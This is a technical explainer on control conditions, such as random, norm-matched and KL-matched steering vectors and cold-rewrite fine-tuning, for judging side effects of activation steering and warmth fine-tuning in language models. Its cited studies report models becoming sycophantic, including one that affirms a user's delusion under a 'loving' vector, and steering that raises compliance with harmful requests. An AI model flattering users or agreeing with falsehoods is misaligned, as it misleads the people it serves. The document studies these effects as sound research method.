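# Control Conditions for Judging the Side Effects of Activation Steering and Value Fine-Tuning

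## Why a side effect needs a comparison

An *edit* is a deliberate change that researchers make to a language model's behaviour, either by steering its activations while it runs or by fine-tuning its weights. The *target trait* is the trait or value they set out to change, such as warmth or honesty. Other behaviours often shift along with it, and any such shift is a *side effect*, or spillover. A *control condition* is a second intervention that shares some features of the edit but lacks the feature whose effect is in question. Controls help researchers work out how much of a side effect comes from the particular edit and how much would have followed from almost any intervention of the same kind.

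Activation steering usually has side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight models towards about fifty behaviours, one at a time, and had a separate model score the replies on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly shifted 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. Most of these shifts were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but the strongest exceeded a full point on one of the models.

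### Steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from a token's current list and adds the result to it. The running total that passes from layer to layer is called the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the stream's final state. A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, so we can speak of directions and lengths in that space.

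A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations in order to change behaviour. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) gives a simple recipe: run the model on a prompt that expresses a property (love) and on one that expresses its opposite (hate), record the activations at one layer, and subtract. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds of contrast pairs. In their pairs the same multiple-choice question appears twice, once with the answer letter that shows the trait and once with the letter that shows its opposite. Whatever the two halves have in common cancels in the subtraction, and averaging over many pairs reduces the noise:

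v = (1/n) × Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations at the chosen layer for the two halves of pair i, and n is the number of pairs. While the model writes its answer, the researchers add the vector to the activations h at that layer:

h′ = h + c v

The number c is the steering strength. A negative c steers the model away from the trait, and steering too strongly in either direction degrades the text. Values of c are hard to compare across studies. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) scales every vector to length one and uses a strength of 2,000 on Gemma 2 27B but 200 on Qwen 3 32B, whose activations are smaller. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) instead gives strength as a fraction of the average length of the model's activations.

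Their work also includes an example of a side effect. A user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that their paintings predict future events. Without steering, the model politely pushes back and suggests a test. With a "loving" vector at strength 0.1, it calls the user's art "a profound gift of presence and love made visible". At strength −0.1, it rejects the claim more bluntly than it does by default. The vector came from stories about characters who feel love, and nothing in the method refers to agreeing with delusions.

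### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes, so the new behaviour persists without a vector at run time. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and answers that show the desired trait, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this for warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 model replies in 1,617 real conversations in warmer language, keeping the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations.

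In preference fine-tuning, a person or another model picks the better of two answers to each prompt, such as the more honest or the more caring one. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones, either directly or by using scores from a separate reward model trained to predict the choices. Because each comparison records which answer was preferred but not why, training can reinforce any trait that is more common in the preferred answers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may implicitly reward warmth over correctness when the two conflict.

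### What the unedited baseline leaves open

The obvious comparison is with the *unedited baseline*, which is the original model measured on the same prompts with no intervention. This comparison accounts for the difficulty of the prompts and the model's existing tendencies. Given enough prompts, it also distinguishes a real shift from chance.

In an invented example, researchers steer a chat model to be warmer. On a set of prompts in which users state false claims, the unedited model agrees 20% of the time and the steered model agrees 34% of the time, a side effect of 14 percentage points. How much of that increase is due to the edit?

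In one sense all of it does, since nothing else differed between the two runs. But researchers usually want to claim something narrower, such as that the warmth direction makes this model agree with falsehoods. The steered run differed from the unedited run in several ways. Steering pushed on the activations, the push had a certain size, and its direction came from a particular set of examples that may have contained more than warmth. The unedited run has none of these features, so comparing against it shows only their combined effect of 14 points.

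Much evaluation work still stops at this comparison. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) defines an entanglement score for steering methods as the root mean square difference between steered and unsteered scores across all datasets outside the target. This is a reasonable measure of overall change. However, a crude method that disrupts the whole model can get the same score as a precise one whose target trait is linked to other behaviours, and the two problems need different remedies.

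### Rival causes

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) point out in *STEERCHECK* that a change in behaviour after steering may come from the intended concept, from a direction that disrupts the model broadly, from an artefact of how the researchers built the vector, or from a general tendency to oppose the user. Fine-tuning introduces further possible causes.

A steering vector can cause a side effect just by disturbing the activations. Each layer was trained on activations in a certain range, and a long enough vector can push them out of it whatever its direction. If a model's habit of correcting users is fragile, almost any disturbance might weaken it. Kelkar and colleagues tested random directions of the same length as their anti-sycophancy vectors (sycophancy is agreeing with users whether or not they are right). These barely changed Gemma's sycophancy but reduced Qwen's on average, with wide variation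 between directions. Luo and colleagues found that random directions produced on average 26.5% of the effect of their own anti-sycophancy vector on Qwen3-14B. Both results concern the target trait. For side effects, Ong and colleagues report a much smaller figure, with random directions moving their judged scores by only about 0.007. The size of the effect evidently varies with the model and the measure, so each study needs to measure it rather than rely on a figure from another.

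The reversal in the "loving" experiment is some evidence that the vector does more than disturb the model, because disturbance alone should look much the same whether the vector is added or subtracted. The reversal doesn't show what the vector contains, which may depend on how it was built. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions in which A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected". They then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. If the vector had captured the meaning, its effect should have moved to the new letter. Under all five reassignments, the effect followed the old letter more than the meaning, and under two of them the vector pushed the model away from the answer it was supposed to favour. On a different dataset, of judgements about everyday morality, the effect followed the meaning.

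The invented warmth vector could have the same kind of flaw. If the warm halves of its contrast pairs also agreed with the user more often than the cold halves did, the vector would include agreement from the start, and some of the 14 points would come from the choice of examples. Sofroniew and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their emotion vectors sometimes responded to matters unrelated to emotion, so they removed from the vectors the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral transcripts. They still expect some confounds to remain.

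Fine-tuning on any data may cause side effects, because new training can erode the effects of earlier training even when the two are unrelated. Siu and colleagues cite studies in which supervised fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety weakened fairness and the avoidance of toxic output. Among the five warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues, the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the other four roughly held their level. General damage is therefore a plausible explanation for the smallest model's errors, but a weaker one for the others'.

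The topic or format of the training prompts can also cause a side effect. A model trained only on emotional conversations gets no practice at correcting facts, whether its answers are warm or cold. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled equally from factual, creative, technical and other kinds of request, and they kept refusals in the data because leaving them out might have taught the models to stop refusing. Format is harder to control. Their warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals (734 characters against 877), and shorter replies tended to contain more errors. Adjusting for length cut the average rise in errors only from 7.43 points to 6.99, so length explained little of it. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask whether another side effect of warmth fine-tuning, weaker resistance to harmful requests, comes from empathy itself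 or from the way developers construct the data. Format can also hide an effect. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions about sycophancy, and what it learned did not carry over to open-ended questions.

Finally, the target trait may bring related behaviours with it. People who want to seem warm often soften unwelcome truths, and a model that learned from human writing may have learned the two together. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had thirteen models play characters of varying agreeableness. In nine of them, more agreeable characters were significantly more sycophantic, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-OSS 20B, however, the correlation was negative, at −0.48. Some side effects can also be separated from the trait. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes vectors optimised to drop the component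 that lowers safety. On average, they kept all of the intended effect in two models and about 88% in a third.

Anyone who blames steering needs to rule out this last cause, the warmth itself. If warmth leads a model to agree with falsehoods, a model that became warm in any other way would do so too, and switching methods would not help. For someone claiming only that warmth leads to agreement with falsehoods, this cause is the claim itself and not a rival explanation.

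### The attributable effect

Let E be the rate of some behaviour under the edit, U the rate in the unedited model and C the rate under a control condition. The *attributable effect* is the shift under the edit minus the shift under the control:

attributable effect = (E − U) − (C − U) = E − C

The unedited rate cancels out, so measuring it more carefully does not improve the estimate, which depends on the researchers' choice of control. In the invented example, the attributable effect is 34 − C points. If agreement stays at 20% under the control, all 14 points are attributed to the edit, and if it also reaches 34%, none are.

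A side effect can even look larger against a control than against the unedited model. Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of their models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, and in some conditions the cold models made fewer errors than the originals, so warmth fine-tuning looks more harmful against them than against the unedited baseline. Gao and colleagues instead subtract the average effect of five random vectors. Both procedures yield an attributable effect, but they remove different things, so readers need to know which control was used to interpret either figure.

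The unedited baseline is still needed to calculate a *share* of the side effect, (E − C) / (E − U). It is also needed to check whether the control itself changed anything and whether the behaviour had room to change. In the tests by Kelkar and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B already gave the sycophantic answer 84% of the time, which left little room for a rise. Subtracting the control result assumes that the features the edit and the control share contribute equally to both, and no baseline can check this. If a push along the warmth direction disturbs the model more than a random push of the same length, subtracting the random result removes too little.

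The 14 points thus have no single correct division. Each kind of control aims at a particular rival cause:

| Rival cause | Control meant to remove it |
|---|---|
| Disturbance of the activations as such | Random steering vectors, scaled to push as hard as the vector under test |
| Construction of the vector | Vectors made from real activations, such as the original contrast pairs with their labels shuffled, and vectors for unrelated concepts made by the same recipe |
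| Exposure to any training at all | Fine-tuning on harmless data unrelated to the target trait, with the same settings |
| Topic or format of the training prompts | Fine-tuning on the same prompts, with answers that lack the target trait |
| Behaviours that come with the target trait | The unedited model, with a prompt that instructs it to show the trait |

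## Random steering vectors

The simplest control for a steering vector is a vector of the same length in a random direction. If the steering vector produces a side effect and random vectors do not, then adding a vector of that length is not enough to cause it. This control needs no data or training.

### How to build one

Let v be the steering vector under test and d the width of the model, meaning the number of entries in each activation. The procedure is as follows:

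1. Draw d numbers independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and variance one. Together they form a vector g.
2. Divide g by its own length, which leaves a direction of length one.
3. Multiply the result by the length of v, so that r = ‖v‖ × g / ‖g‖.
4. Run the model with r in place of v, at the same layer, token positions and steering strength: h′ = h + c r.
5. Repeat with fresh draws, and compare the effect of v with the average and the spread of the random results.

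The first step uses a normal distribution because it favours no direction. Numbers drawn evenly between −1 and 1 would fill a cube, so directions towards its corners would come up more often. The finished vector is *isotropic*, since every direction was equally likely, and *norm-matched*, since it has the same length as v.

Matching the token positions is as important as matching the layer. Ong and colleagues add their vectors at every token of the prompt and the answer, while Gao and colleagues add theirs at a single position just before the answer. A random vector added at every token would be a far larger intervention than a real one added at a single token, even if the two had the same length. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered the kinds of events in generated stories and used the same sampling seeds in every condition to reduce chance differences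 in word-by-word sampling between the steered and control stories.

The number of random vectors varies widely between studies. Jung and colleagues used one, Gao and colleagues used five, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used 20 for each of 109 steering settings. Random controls can also be used with methods that do not add a vector. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations within a plane that contains the trait direction, and its control applies the same rotation in a random plane.

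### Almost every random vector is at right angles to the edit

In ordinary three-dimensional space, two random directions often come out fairly close together. In thousands of dimensions they almost never do.

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. To find the typical cosine between r and v, turn the coordinate axes so that v lies along the first one. The cosine is then the first coordinate of a random vector of length one. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine itself averages zero, because r and −r are equally likely. Its standard deviation is therefore:

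√(1/d) = 1/√d

At a width of 5,120, the cosine between a random vector and the edit has a standard deviation of about 0.014. About 95% of draws fall within 1.6 degrees of a right angle, and the chance of a cosine beyond 0.1 in either direction is less than one in a trillion. The models in Raj's study have widths of 3,584 and 4,096, which give standard deviations of 0.017 and 0.016. Random vectors therefore test only directions nearly at right angles to the edit, however many researchers draw. They give no information about directions that partly resemble the edit, such as the vector for a related trait.

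The same argument applies to any small set of directions that matters to the model's output. A random vector has on average k/d of its squared length in a given set of k perpendicular directions. Gao and colleagues found that they needed at most 16 directions per model to capture those that most affect its choice between answer letters. The part of their steering vector along these directions had 15.4% of the squared length, yet it kept 96.3% of the effect in which the vector followed the old answer letter. In a model of width 4,096, a random vector has on average about 0.4% of its squared length in 16 given directions, so a random vector as long as the real one changes the part of the activation that decides the answer far less.

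A little calculus shows what the average and the spread of the random results measure. Let f be a model's score for some behaviour, L the length of the push and u a random direction of length one. For a small push,

f(h + L u) ≈ f(h) + L (s · u) + ½ L² (uᵀ H u)

Here s is the gradient of f, which points in the direction where the score rises fastest, and H describes how the score curves. Averaging over many draws removes the middle term, because u and −u are equally likely, and turns the last one into L² tr(H) / 2d, where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures along all d axes. The average therefore measures the harm or help from leaving the usual activation, regardless of direction, and it grows with the square of the strength. The middle term makes the effect vary between draws, with a standard deviation of L‖s‖/√d. The approximation doesn't cover large pushes, but it explains why random vectors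 can have an average effect near zero while individual draws still change the behaviour.

### Conflicting results

Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviours in areas such as coding, tutoring, customer support and safety. For each behaviour they tried to steer in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed fluent. They then generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths across that range, four answers at each. They fitted a straight line to the judge model's scores and multiplied its slope, the change per unit of strength, by the width of the range to get the total change.

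Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. Taken at face value, the median of 0.20 to 0.25 points is about thirty times the 0.007 points for a random direction, even though the random direction was applied at 7.5 times the calibrated strength.

That ratio overstates how much larger the real vectors' side effects are. The median covers only the significant effects, and the design could not detect changes smaller than about 0.10 to 0.12, so the median leaves out small effects. The random control also covered just six cells with one random seed, compared with more than 3,000 tested pairs in each model. The behaviour the judge was scoring accounted for 34% to 49% of the variance in side-effect size, and the steered behaviour for only 5% to 15%, so six cells could easily miss the behaviours that change most readily. A fuller control would probably narrow the gap,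 but the random effects would have to be much larger to close it.

Several studies of target traits also found that random vectors have little effect on the trait. Raj steered four models on seven behaviours and measured the probability each model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. The real vectors shifted this probability by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, while the random ones shifted it by close to zero. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector for using analogies raised a graded score on Gemma 2 9B from about 3.22 to 3.94, and random vectors of the same length left it at 3.22. Vu and Nguyen found that rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models.

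The evidence on the other side includes *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues, 2026), a study that asked three medical models whether chest X-rays showed pneumonia. The researchers built one vector from statements about the presence and absence of pneumonia, and another from X-rays of patients with and without it. A third came from prompts that favoured "yes" and prompts that favoured "no", with no medical content. For each vector, they also tested 20 random vectors at the same layer and strength.

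They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's pneumonia calls that are right with the share of real cases it finds. For one model, MedGemma, F1 rose from 0.576 without steering to 0.868 with the pneumonia-text vector and 0.859 with the X-ray vector. The yes/no vector did just as well, at 0.873. Random vectors could also cause large shifts. For another model, CheXOne, the results for all three chosen vectors fell within or near the range for random vectors. For MedGemma, the results for the yes/no and X-ray vectors also overlapped or nearly overlapped with the random range.

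The revised version of *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) reports that random directions alone raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Kelkar and colleagues had mixed results for sycophancy, with random vectors changing Qwen's behaviour but barely changing Gemma's.

### Why the results differ

Steering strength is one likely reason. The effect of a steering vector depends on its length relative to the activation it is added to. Vu and Nguyen explain that current models rescale each activation to a standard length before using it, so its direction matters more than its length. A steering vector at right angles to the activation turns it by about 6 degrees if the vector is a tenth as long as the activation, and by 45 degrees if they are the same length.

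The studies used very different steering strengths. Ong and colleagues kept their real vectors to strengths at which the text stayed fluent. Farina and colleagues tried nine strengths from 1 to 500 at five layers, and for each vector they kept the combination with the best F1 on 100 images. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used steering vectors much larger than the changes that occur naturally in the models' activations. In Qwen, a random direction had a normalised effect of 0.175, against 0.544 for the real vector. A typical overlap of one or two per cent with the real vector cannot account for a third of its effect, so the random direction probably changed the answers in some other way. Strength does not fully explain when random directions have an effect, because the random direction in Ong and colleagues' control did almost nothing at 7.5 times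 the calibrated setting.

Whether a random vector does harm can also depend on the layer where it is added, so a control run at a different layer from the edit is of little use. Activations grow longer with depth, as Vu and Nguyen show for Qwen2.5-7B, so a vector of fixed length is a stronger push early in the model than late. But an early push also passes through more layers, which may amplify or weaken it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, comparison directions of matched size began to affect the answer at late depths.

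The number of answers a push changes also depends on how close the model already is to changing its answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.48 on each of 100 images, and answers "yes" when the probability is above 0.5. A push that raises the probability to 0.52 changes all 100 answers, although it moves a graded measure by only 0.04. If the probability had started at 0.10, the same push would have changed none of them.

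MedGemma was in the first situation. The test set had 390 X-rays with pneumonia and 234 without, so a model that labels every image as pneumonia gets an F1 of 2 × 390 / (2 × 390 + 234) = 0.769, well above the unsteered MedGemma's 0.576. Almost anything that makes MedGemma label more images as pneumonia can therefore improve its score, including a random vector that happens to have this effect. The unsteered model could already distinguish X-rays with pneumonia from those without fairly well, but the cut-off of 0.5 was unsuitable. When Farina and colleagues chose a better cut-off for each condition on separate images, the apparent gain disappeared, with the unsteered model reaching 0.891 and the pneumonia-text vector 0.885.

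Only the third model, NV-Reason, clearly benefited from the disease vectors after this correction. Its F1 rose from 0.769, the score for calling every image pneumonia, to 0.862 with the text vector and 0.873 with the X-ray vector. Without steering, the model gave almost no probability to "Yes" or "No" as its first word. Farina and colleagues think steering helped partly by getting the model to answer in the expected form.

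Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, measured nearness to a threshold directly. They reworded questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly. The model's original margin, meaning how far its score for the correct option exceeded its score for the best rival, predicted well which answers would become wrong, with an AUROC of 0.869 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

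Even when a model is near the threshold between two answers, a push in the wrong direction will not change its answer. Hu and colleagues also tried to repair wrong answers by changing the output of one attention component, a part of the model that moves information between tokens. A change taken from the original wording of the question repaired 13 of 27 failures, while none of 108 random changes of matched size worked. When they repeated the test with the answer options in different orders, the change from the original wording repaired 16 of 37 failures, and none of 148 random changes worked. These were small edits at a single token, so random vectors as large as a trait vector might do more. Still, the results show that a yes-or-no measure does not always make random vectors look powerful.

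Yes-or-no measures can thus exaggerate a small shift or miss it completely, depending on where the cases start. Graded measures are steadier, especially when averaged over many prompts, but an average can hide a few prompts on which the behaviour changed completely, so it helps to report both kinds of measure. For classification tasks, Farina and colleagues also recommend measures such as AUROC that depend only on how the model ranks the cases, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

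### Why one random draw is weak evidence

Generating more text with a single random vector gives a more precise estimate of that vector's effect, but it doesn't show how much the effect varies across random directions. Even if the real steering vector were no different from a random one, it would have the larger effect of the two half the time.

In the invented warmth example, steering raised agreement with false claims from 20% to 34%. Suppose many random vectors would give an average of 23%, with individual vectors ranging from 18% to 28%. Researchers who drew only the vector at 18% would report an attributable effect of 16 points, while a group that drew only the one at 28% would report 6 points. Both groups could get narrow confidence intervals by using thousands of prompts, because those intervals cover variation between prompts but not between random vectors.

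Jung and colleagues used only one random vector in their story experiment, which aimed to change the share of events that alter relations between characters. They removed the vector's small overlap with the real steering vector and used it at every strength. At high strengths, it shifted the content of OLMo's stories by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. Random vectors might usually have this effect on the model, or the effect might be peculiar to this one, and they acknowledge that a single draw is a limited control. They also only added the random vector and never subtracted it. Running both r and −r would be an easy improvement, since averaging the two results cancels the part of the effect that reverses with the sign and leaves an estimate of the general disturbance.

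The number of random draws needed depends on the claim. Even with 20 per setting, Raj treats the comparison with the most extreme random results as descriptive, not as a formal significance test.

### What a random vector rules out

When the real vector produces a side effect and a good number of random ones do not, researchers can reject the explanation that adding any vector of that length, at the same layer and positions, would have caused it. This shows only that the vector's direction matters.

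A random vector of the same length does not even rule out that the real vector simply damages the model. Jung and colleagues ran a pilot on Gemma-4-31B before they settled on OLMo. At a moderate strength, the share of social events fell by about 12 points when they added the real vector and about 14 when they subtracted it. It fell because the stories had become incoherent. The annotating model flagged 51 of the 60 as degenerate, and at the two higher strengths it flagged all of them. None of the stories written under the random vector was degenerate, although that vector had the same length. Subtracting the random result would therefore have attributed the whole fall to the "social" direction, when most of it came from the degenerate text. Because vectors of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts, some researchers instead match the control on its effect on the model's output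 (KL matching).

A random vector also lacks whatever the real vector picked up from its examples. MedGemma's yes/no vector had no medical content, yet it matched the disease vectors. A comparison with random vectors alone could not have revealed this, because a random vector does not particularly push the model to answer "yes". To test for such flaws, researchers need controls made from real activations, such as sign-randomized vectors or vectors for other concepts.

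Random vectors also cannot detect side effects that most learned vectors share. In Ong and colleagues' data, a single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects. Vectors for different behaviours made the model either more expansive, with more examples and unrequested suggestions, or more terse. A researcher who steers for one of these behaviours and finds longer answers would see a clear difference from the random control, even if dozens of other learned vectors lengthen answers just as much. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* gives a direct example in Qwen, where the real vector had a clearly larger effect than the random one, but three comparison directions with structure of their own had larger effects (0.612 to 0.665) than the real vector (0.544). In Llama, by contrast, the real vector reached 0.824 and no comparison direction exceeded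 0.085.

If random vectors reproduce a side effect, researchers cannot attribute it to the trait on that evidence, but the steering vector may still carry the trait. The two kinds of vector might change the behaviour through different mechanisms, or the measure might be too crude to distinguish them. A difference from random vectors shows that a direction has a distinctive effect, but not necessarily the intended one. MedGemma's pneumonia-text vector, for example, had an effect outside the random range but brought no improvement once the cut-off was set correctly.

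Finally, a random control applies only to the behaviours researchers measure with it. Raj's comparison with random vectors covers the target behaviours. Steering also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, by an average of 10.2 percentage points, and made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. The loss in text prediction tended to grow with the length of the added vector relative to the activations (rank correlation 0.82). General disturbance would produce that pattern, but Raj reports both losses against the unedited model. Running the random vectors on the same problems and text would show how much of each loss comes from adding a vector of that size, whatever its direction.

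## Matching the strength of the control to the strength of the edit

A random vector of the same length as the edit can still be a much weaker intervention, as in the pilot by Jung and colleagues. Researchers can match on quantities other than length, but whichever they choose, the control and the edit can still differ in other ways.

| What the control matches | What this holds fixed | What it leaves free |
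|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector | Size of the push | How much the output changes |
| Length relative to the activations | Size of the push compared with the activation it acts on | How much the output changes |
| Change in output probabilities | Average change in the model's predictions on neutral prompts | Changes on other prompts, and how unusual the activations become |
| Loss of fluency | Visible damage to the text | Changes in content that leave the text fluent |
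| Change in the target trait | Amount of the trait | Disturbance to everything else |

### Equal length

Matching lengths is easy and needs no extra runs of the model, but length has no fixed relation to behaviour. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) points out that any invertible linear change to a layer's coordinates leaves the output unchanged if the later layers undo it. For example, stretching one axis of the activations tenfold and shrinking the weights applied to it by the same factor would not change the model's behaviour, but it would change which vectors have equal length.

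Relative length corrects for the size of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, add a‖h‖w to each activation h, where w is a direction of length one and a is the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. This changes nothing for an ordinary random control, because equal fractions are equal lengths when the control and the edit act on the same tokens at the same layer. It helps when comparing layers or models, whose activations can differ greatly in length. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker steered, the typical length was about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. Equal fractions still had unequal effects. In Gemma, a strength of 0.01 changed the model's predictions about as much as 0.1 did in the other two models, and a strength of 0.1 changed them about 100 times as much.

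### Equal change in output probabilities

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p(y) is the unedited model's probability for the next token y, and q(y) is the steered model's, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability and positive otherwise. κ is its average over a set of neutral prompts. To KL-match a control, researchers adjust its strength until its κ equals that of the edit. Luo and colleagues choose the strength using only the neutral prompts, so that the behaviour they want to study cannot influence the choice. They measure κ over 16 tokens and accept any value between 0.09 and 0.11.

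A short derivation shows why vectors of equal length can have very different values of κ. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score, or logit. For a small push, the change in each logit is proportional to the steering strength c, so write it as c δ(y), where δ(y) is the change per unit of strength. The steered probabilities are then

q(y) = p(y) e^(c δ(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) e^(c δ(y))

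Putting this into the definition of KL gives

KL = log Z − c × (mean of δ)

where the mean weights each token by p(y). For small c, log Z is approximately c × (mean of δ) + ½c² × (variance of δ). The two terms in c cancel, leaving half of c² times the variance. Averaging over the neutral prompts gives

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

Here v is the steering vector and F is the local Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to a small push in each direction from its usual activations. The product vᵀFv is the average variance of δ. It is large when the vector raises the logits of some likely tokens and lowers those of others, and zero when the vector shifts all logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

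Two vectors of the same length can have very different values of vᵀFv. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions effectively matter to the next token. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the typical number ranged from about 18 at an early layer to 131 near the output. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B it was only 3 to 6 out of 4,096, although this estimate covers just the 50 strongest directions. A random vector has little of its length in so few directions. Researchers choose a trait vector because it affects the output, so its vᵀFv will often be larger than that of a random vector of the same length.

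Luo and colleagues also use the formula to explain what KL matching isolates. Let f again be the model's score for some behaviour, with gradient s. A small push changes the score by about c (s · v), and solving the equation for κ gives c = √(2κ / vᵀFv). Hence

change in f ≈ √(2κ) × (s · v) / √(vᵀFv)

With κ fixed, vectors differ only in how much they change the behaviour for a given disturbance to the output, which is close to what researchers mean by a specific effect.

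### A worked example

Take two invented vectors of length one, a warmth vector with vᵀFv = 0.0125 and a random vector with vᵀFv = 0.0025. At a strength of 4, they give:

- warmth vector: κ ≈ ½ × 4² × 0.0125 = 0.1
- random vector: κ ≈ ½ × 4² × 0.0025 = 0.02

The random vector has the right length but changes the model's predictions only a fifth as much. To reach 0.1, it needs a strength of

c = √(2 × 0.1 / 0.0025) = √80 ≈ 8.9

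In the earlier warmth example, agreement with false claims rose from 20% to 34% under the edit and to 23% on average under random vectors. If both ran at strength 4, the effect attributable to warmth is 11 points, and the side effect looks specific to warmth. At low strengths, the average effect of random vectors grows with the square of the strength. If that still holds at strength 8.9, the 3-point rise under random vectors becomes 15 points, agreement reaches 35%, and none of the edit's effect can be attributed to warmth. If the rise grows only in proportion to the strength, agreement reaches about 27%, and 7 points can still be attributed to warmth. The researchers would have to run the random vectors at strength 8.9 to find out.

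Sadeghi and Becker found one effect that survived a KL-matched control and one that did not. They asked three models 4,000 factual questions, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and steered the models towards "unknown". Among wrong answers that a model gave inconsistently, steering raised the share of "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. A random direction at equal KL raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of this effect depends on the direction. Steering also corrected some wrong answers to questions that the model had answered correctly in at least one of five extra attempts. The "unknown" direction corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these, and the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, but the results give no reason to attribute the corrections to the "unknown" direction. Sadeghi and Becker think that small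 perturbations changed the model's answer where the alternatives were nearly tied.

### Objections to KL matching

The value of κ depends on the choice of neutral prompts. A warmth vector might hardly change a model's predictions on encyclopedia sentences but greatly change its replies to a grieving user. A control matched on the encyclopedia sentences would then be too weak for the conversations in which the side effect appears. Sadeghi and Becker themselves warn that equal KL on neutral text need not mean equal disruption of the task. Because κ is an average, a slight change on every prompt can give the same value as a large change on a few.

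The number of tokens matters too. Sadeghi and Becker look only at the first token after each of 200 neutral sentences, whereas Luo and colleagues look at 16 tokens. Two vectors could match on the first token and diverge later, so a value of κ is hard to interpret without the prompts and the number of tokens used to measure it.

The intended change can also count as disturbance. If a warmth vector makes the model write more warmly even after neutral prompts, its κ includes some of that warmth, and the control has to match that amount by disturbing the model in other ways. Wang and colleagues avoid this by leaving the target words out of the calculation. They could do so because they were steering verb forms, such as "run" to "runs", but there is no comparable list of words for warmth.

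The formula also fails for large steps. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves that its error grows with the cube of the step. Wang and colleagues derived a distance within which the formula is guaranteed to be accurate, but the typical step in their tests on a small artificial model was 82 to 1,183 times longer. Researchers can still measure κ directly by running the steered model. Luo and colleagues found that κ did grow roughly with the square of the strength in all 12 of their fits. However, the behavioural effect per unit of √κ varied, so a comparison at one value of κ does not predict the result at another.

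A more serious worry is that raising a random vector's strength may push activations outside their normal range. Suppose the activations in the worked example have length 10. At strength 4, a random vector turns an activation by about 22 degrees and lengthens it to 10.8. At strength 8.9, it turns it by about 42 degrees and lengthens it to 13.4. Later layers may never have received such an activation in training, and the resulting errors might not show up in predictions on neutral sentences. The control would then do too much damage, which would make the attributable effect too small.

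A control matched to the edit by length may thus be too weak, and one matched by KL may be too strong. It makes sense to run both, since an effect that appears against both controls does not depend on which match is right. Exact matching matters less when a control much stronger than the edit still does almost nothing, as Ong and colleagues found.

### Separating angle from length

Adding a vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) studied these changes separately in seven models, using datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They first trained simple classifiers to recognise each concept from the activations. For one sentiment dataset in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 92.5% with the whole activation, 92.4% with its direction alone and 53.4%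 with its length alone, where guessing gives about 50%. The other datasets and models followed the same pattern, so these concepts lie in the direction of the activation.

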